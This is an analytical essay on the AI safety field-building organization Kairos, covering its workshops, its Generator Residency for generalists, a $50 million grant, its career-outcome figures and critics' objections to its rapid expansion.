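In November 2025 Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project (GCP), which runs intensive three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. GCP's leaders had accepted other jobs, and the workshops might have stopped if no other organization had taken them over. Kairos paused them while it looked for a director, who would also run the OASIS retreats for student organizers. It expected to hold the next workshop in March or April 2026.

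Kairos argued that the workshops gave people without a technical background a way into the field. The workshops cost about as much per participant as SPAR, even though they were in person, and Kairos believed that their effect on each participant was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. This is a weak claim, because a workshop with a tenth of SPAR's effect would satisfy it, and SPAR would then be ten times better value at the same cost.

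Kairos soon became more enthusiastic about workshops. By late summer 2026, it expected to run a total of six in-person workshops between June and November, with about 30 people at each. It called short workshops the best way it knew to get people who had already come across AI safety to switch to it full-time, which is a different goal from introducing newcomers to the field. Kairos did not publish the results that had persuaded it.

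### The case for generalists

Kairos made its main argument for widening its work in April 2026, in a post announcing a new program for generalists. It defined generalists as people who run programs, manage staff, recruit, make grants or found organizations. Kairos estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with around 300 in seven programs for other kinds of work. It argued that generalists were harder to find than researchers and that the lack of them was now holding the field back more, though it did not claim that they mattered more.

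The estimate is rough, because it extrapolates from data that ended in late 2024 and treats part-time and full-time programs alike. Kairos was also responsible for a good part of the imbalance, since its list of research fellowships includes SPAR, which it calls the largest in the field. The seven non-research programs include Pathfinder, but Kairos wrote that the vast majority of Pathfinder fellows still intended to become researchers. So the number of people training to be generalists was probably well below 300.

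The evidence from hiring is more direct, but it is anecdotal. Kairos talked to about 30 senior leaders in the field over six months. It reported that research jobs often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs might get hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who met the basic requirements. It did not name the organizations because it had not asked their permission.

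Those requirements included a good knowledge of AI safety, and several readers questioned whether employers needed it. One, who works in operations at a think tank, wrote that a good manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks, but that management is much harder to teach. Another had spent more than 12 years building organizations and kept getting rejected for having no background in AI safety. Covarrubias replied that a program manager at a small organization makes strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers to the field tend to get them wrong. In Covarrubias's experience, it could take months to learn enough, and many people never did, although larger organizations could make more use of specialists from outside the field. Covarrubias's view implies that the field needs training programs, while the readers' view implies that employers could fill many of the jobs by changing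 whom they interview.

MATS Research found a different shortage. It interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organizations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. The two findings are compatible, since neither suggests that the field mainly needs more junior researchers. But each organization found a shortage close to its own work, because MATS trains researchers and Kairos was about to train generalists.

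Another part of the argument was that Kairos expected funding for AI safety to grow a great deal within two or three years and feared that too few people would be able to spend it well. The amount and timing were uncertain. Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that the next $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

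### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency to train generalists. Constellation lists it as a three-month, in-person program. Residents spent the first few weeks writing project proposals and meeting people in the field, then carried out a project with a budget and a mentor. Some could stay for three more months with a stipend, office space and housing.

About 1,500 people applied for the residency and 27 took part. Gen Stream, a London program for people at an earlier stage, called it excellent but "built for people who are already experienced". Gen Stream has an interest in pointing out that gap, but the criticism is awkward for Kairos, which had justified the residency by arguing that ambitious junior people had nowhere to gain experience.

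*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* contains the residents' own descriptions of their work. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organized a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Chanden Climaco invited 40 leading competitive debaters to a weekend of talks about AI risk. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field and built a training course for new ones. A few residents did other kinds of work, such as building tools for research on whether AI systems have welfare, but most recruited, trained or placed people, so most of the benefit depends on what those people go on to do.

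At least two of the projects outlasted the summer. In November 2026, Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed the Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day course in Washington for technical people moving into policy, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Kairos and Constellation set a harder goal, hoping that within 12 months most residents who wanted a job would be employed full-time at an organization doing important work. For the first group, that means by August 2027.

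### The $50 million grant

Kairos announced the grant around the end of summer 2026, along with ten job openings. The effective altruism *Opportunities Board* listed a September 25 deadline for one of the senior posts. Coefficient Giving had agreed to fund Kairos for two years, and Kairos described the grant as one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. The grant is about 46 times the two earlier grants combined, and larger than the $36 million grant that, according to Stan, supports Redwood Research.

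Kairos decided to expand in February. In October 2025 it had expected only to double or triple its staff by 2027. It had three employees in January 2026 and 12 by the time of the announcement, and it was aiming for 18 by the end of the year. Kairos attributed the change to the shortage of generalists, more confidence in its ability to run ambitious projects, and the greater availability of money.

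Salaries will use only a small part of the $25 million grant. If all 18 employees earned $270,000, the top of the advertised range, their base pay would total just under $5 million a year. Most of the rest presumably goes to student groups, research costs, workshops and new projects, but Kairos did not publish a breakdown.

Some of the money was for expanding Kairos's existing work. A new Groups team would start clubs at top universities, pay regional organizers to serve several clubs each, and arrange for organizers to spend time with other groups. Vy Tran had explored a similar idea during the residency, placing experienced organizers full-time with promising but understaffed clubs. A Workshops team would design events for mid-career professionals and people interested in biosecurity.

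The other teams took Kairos further from student groups. Kairos Labs, due to open in early 2027, would help founders set up new organizations, particularly non-technical ones. A Special Projects team would have a large budget for opportunities that might not last long. Kairos had previously avoided such work in favor of a few large programs, and now called that a mistake.

A Talent Operations team would run Talent Commons, a database of people who have applied to or taken part in AI safety programs. Bryan Sukidi built the core of it during the residency, and Kairos was testing it with MATS and Constellation. Kairos wanted it to become the standard place to look for candidates. That would spare people from introducing themselves to every employer, but one program's poor opinion of someone could also reach all the others. Kairos requires candidates' consent, and they can see everything on their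 profiles and leave at any time. Leaving may be less realistic, though, if most employers come to rely on the database.

Coefficient Giving helped shape the plan it funded. Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, and Asya Bergal in particular, for pushing Kairos to be ambitious and "substantially shaping the strategy" behind the plan. Kairos had also referred readers to Bergal in April for more on why the field needed generalists. The grant is therefore not an independent endorsement of Kairos's strategy.

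### What the career figures show

Kairos's main evidence of impact is that about 80 participants in its programs now work full-time at core AI safety organizations. It used an AI agent to search for everyone in its records, and its staff checked each match by hand. They counted only people at organizations they considered committed to AI safety or policy. Kairos called the figure conservative. This is reasonable because the search probably missed some people and the definition was narrow.

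Those eighty people are probably less than a tenth of everyone Kairos has trained. Kairos had reported training more than 600 people by October 2025, and the spring 2026 round of SPAR added about 400. Many participants were still at university, however, and could not have taken a full-time job yet.

It is harder to know how many of the 80 would have found such jobs without Kairos. Its programs select people who are already able and interested in AI safety, who are the most likely to succeed anyway. Kairos believes it was the main influence for a large fraction of the 80. It pointed out that it reaches people early, that many of them had been in no other AI safety program, and that it surveys participants before and after its programs. But someone who went only through SPAR might have joined another research fellowship if SPAR had rejected them. Surveys can show that participants changed their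 minds, but not what they would have done without Kairos.

Kairos could test this with its own records. Popular SPAR projects turn away many good applicants, so Kairos could compare the careers of people who narrowly got in with those of people who narrowly missed. If both groups found jobs at similar rates, the program would have made little difference to whether people entered the field.

Even when someone owes a job entirely to Kairos, the field may gain less than that person's full work. Kairos said in April that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants. A SPAR graduate who gets one was probably chosen over someone nearly as good, and the field gains the difference between them. The same reasoning favors the Generator Residency, because an employer with no qualified applicants gains much more from getting one.

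Kairos had worried that if very powerful AI arrived soon, students would not finish their training in time to help. When it started, it thought its best participants would need one to three years to have an impact. In 2026 it lowered this estimate to five to nine months, and it gave the new estimate as a reason to invest more in university groups.

The new figure applies only to the people Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder fellows. Its staff had noticed that many of them were moving into the field unusually fast, some by dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. Kairos thought this was mainly because they felt more urgency about AI. It mentioned "different lines of evidence" but did not publish the data.

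This could make people look faster than they are in two ways. Someone who joined a program in January 2026 and had a job by September must have taken less than nine months, while someone from the same program who will need two years is not counted yet. Also, if staff are more likely to notice people who move quickly, speed partly determines who counts as promising. Kairos admitted that it was hard to say exactly whom the estimate covered. A fairer estimate would come from choosing the most promising people when they enter a program and following all of them, including those who stay at university.

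### Objections to the expansion

Kairos posted the announcement on the EA Forum, where readers congratulated it. The announcement drew more criticism on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. One objection was that Kairos was growing too fast, and that if it did so, it should be ready to fire people, because otherwise its leaders would no longer know how to steer it. A related worry was that Kairos was expanding into too many new areas at once and overestimating how easily it could tell success from failure in each.

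Kairos had partly anticipated this by giving each main program its own staff and setting up an operations team. It also called agility one of its strengths and promised to change course when its assumptions failed. Growth makes that harder. *Don't grow your org fast* gives the example of the team behind LessWrong. When its leader decided that in-person work mattered more than the website, almost all of the five or six staff went along, but a team of 20 engineers probably would not have. Kairos had only a handful of people when it changed direction in February 2026, and it will be larger the next time it needs to.

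Fast growth could also lower the quality of the field. *AI safety undervalues founders* plays down that risk, arguing that funders and advanced programs can keep their standards high however many people apply. This is a fair defense of recruiting widely, but it doesn't address the problem of managing a larger staff.

Another LessWrong commenter asked how Kairos would avoid training people who then help AI companies move faster. Someone who runs a student group and advises others replied that Kairos screens applicants for commitment and teaches them to think about whether to work at those companies. Its programs also support people going into policy and politics. The organizer thought the training would probably be worthwhile even if Kairos accidentally produced one capabilities researcher (someone who makes AI more powerful) for every safety researcher, because far fewer people work on safety.

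The commenter was unconvinced and posed a hypothetical. Suppose AI progress at its current speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and high salaries already attract plenty of people to capabilities work. Progress would then be limited by the shortage of safety researchers, and each new one would allow nine more capabilities researchers to contribute. Training one of each would therefore speed up AI progress. The organizer's argument works only if AI companies can advance without more safety research, and the commenter suspected that they can't. The commenter was happier with the programs for generalists, but did not know how much of the $50 million those programs would get, and wanted a serious effort to help people leave jobs where they were making things worse.

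Kairos could help settle this by publishing where the 80 people work. Its count includes only organizations it considers "mission-aligned", but it did not say whether the safety teams at AI companies qualify.
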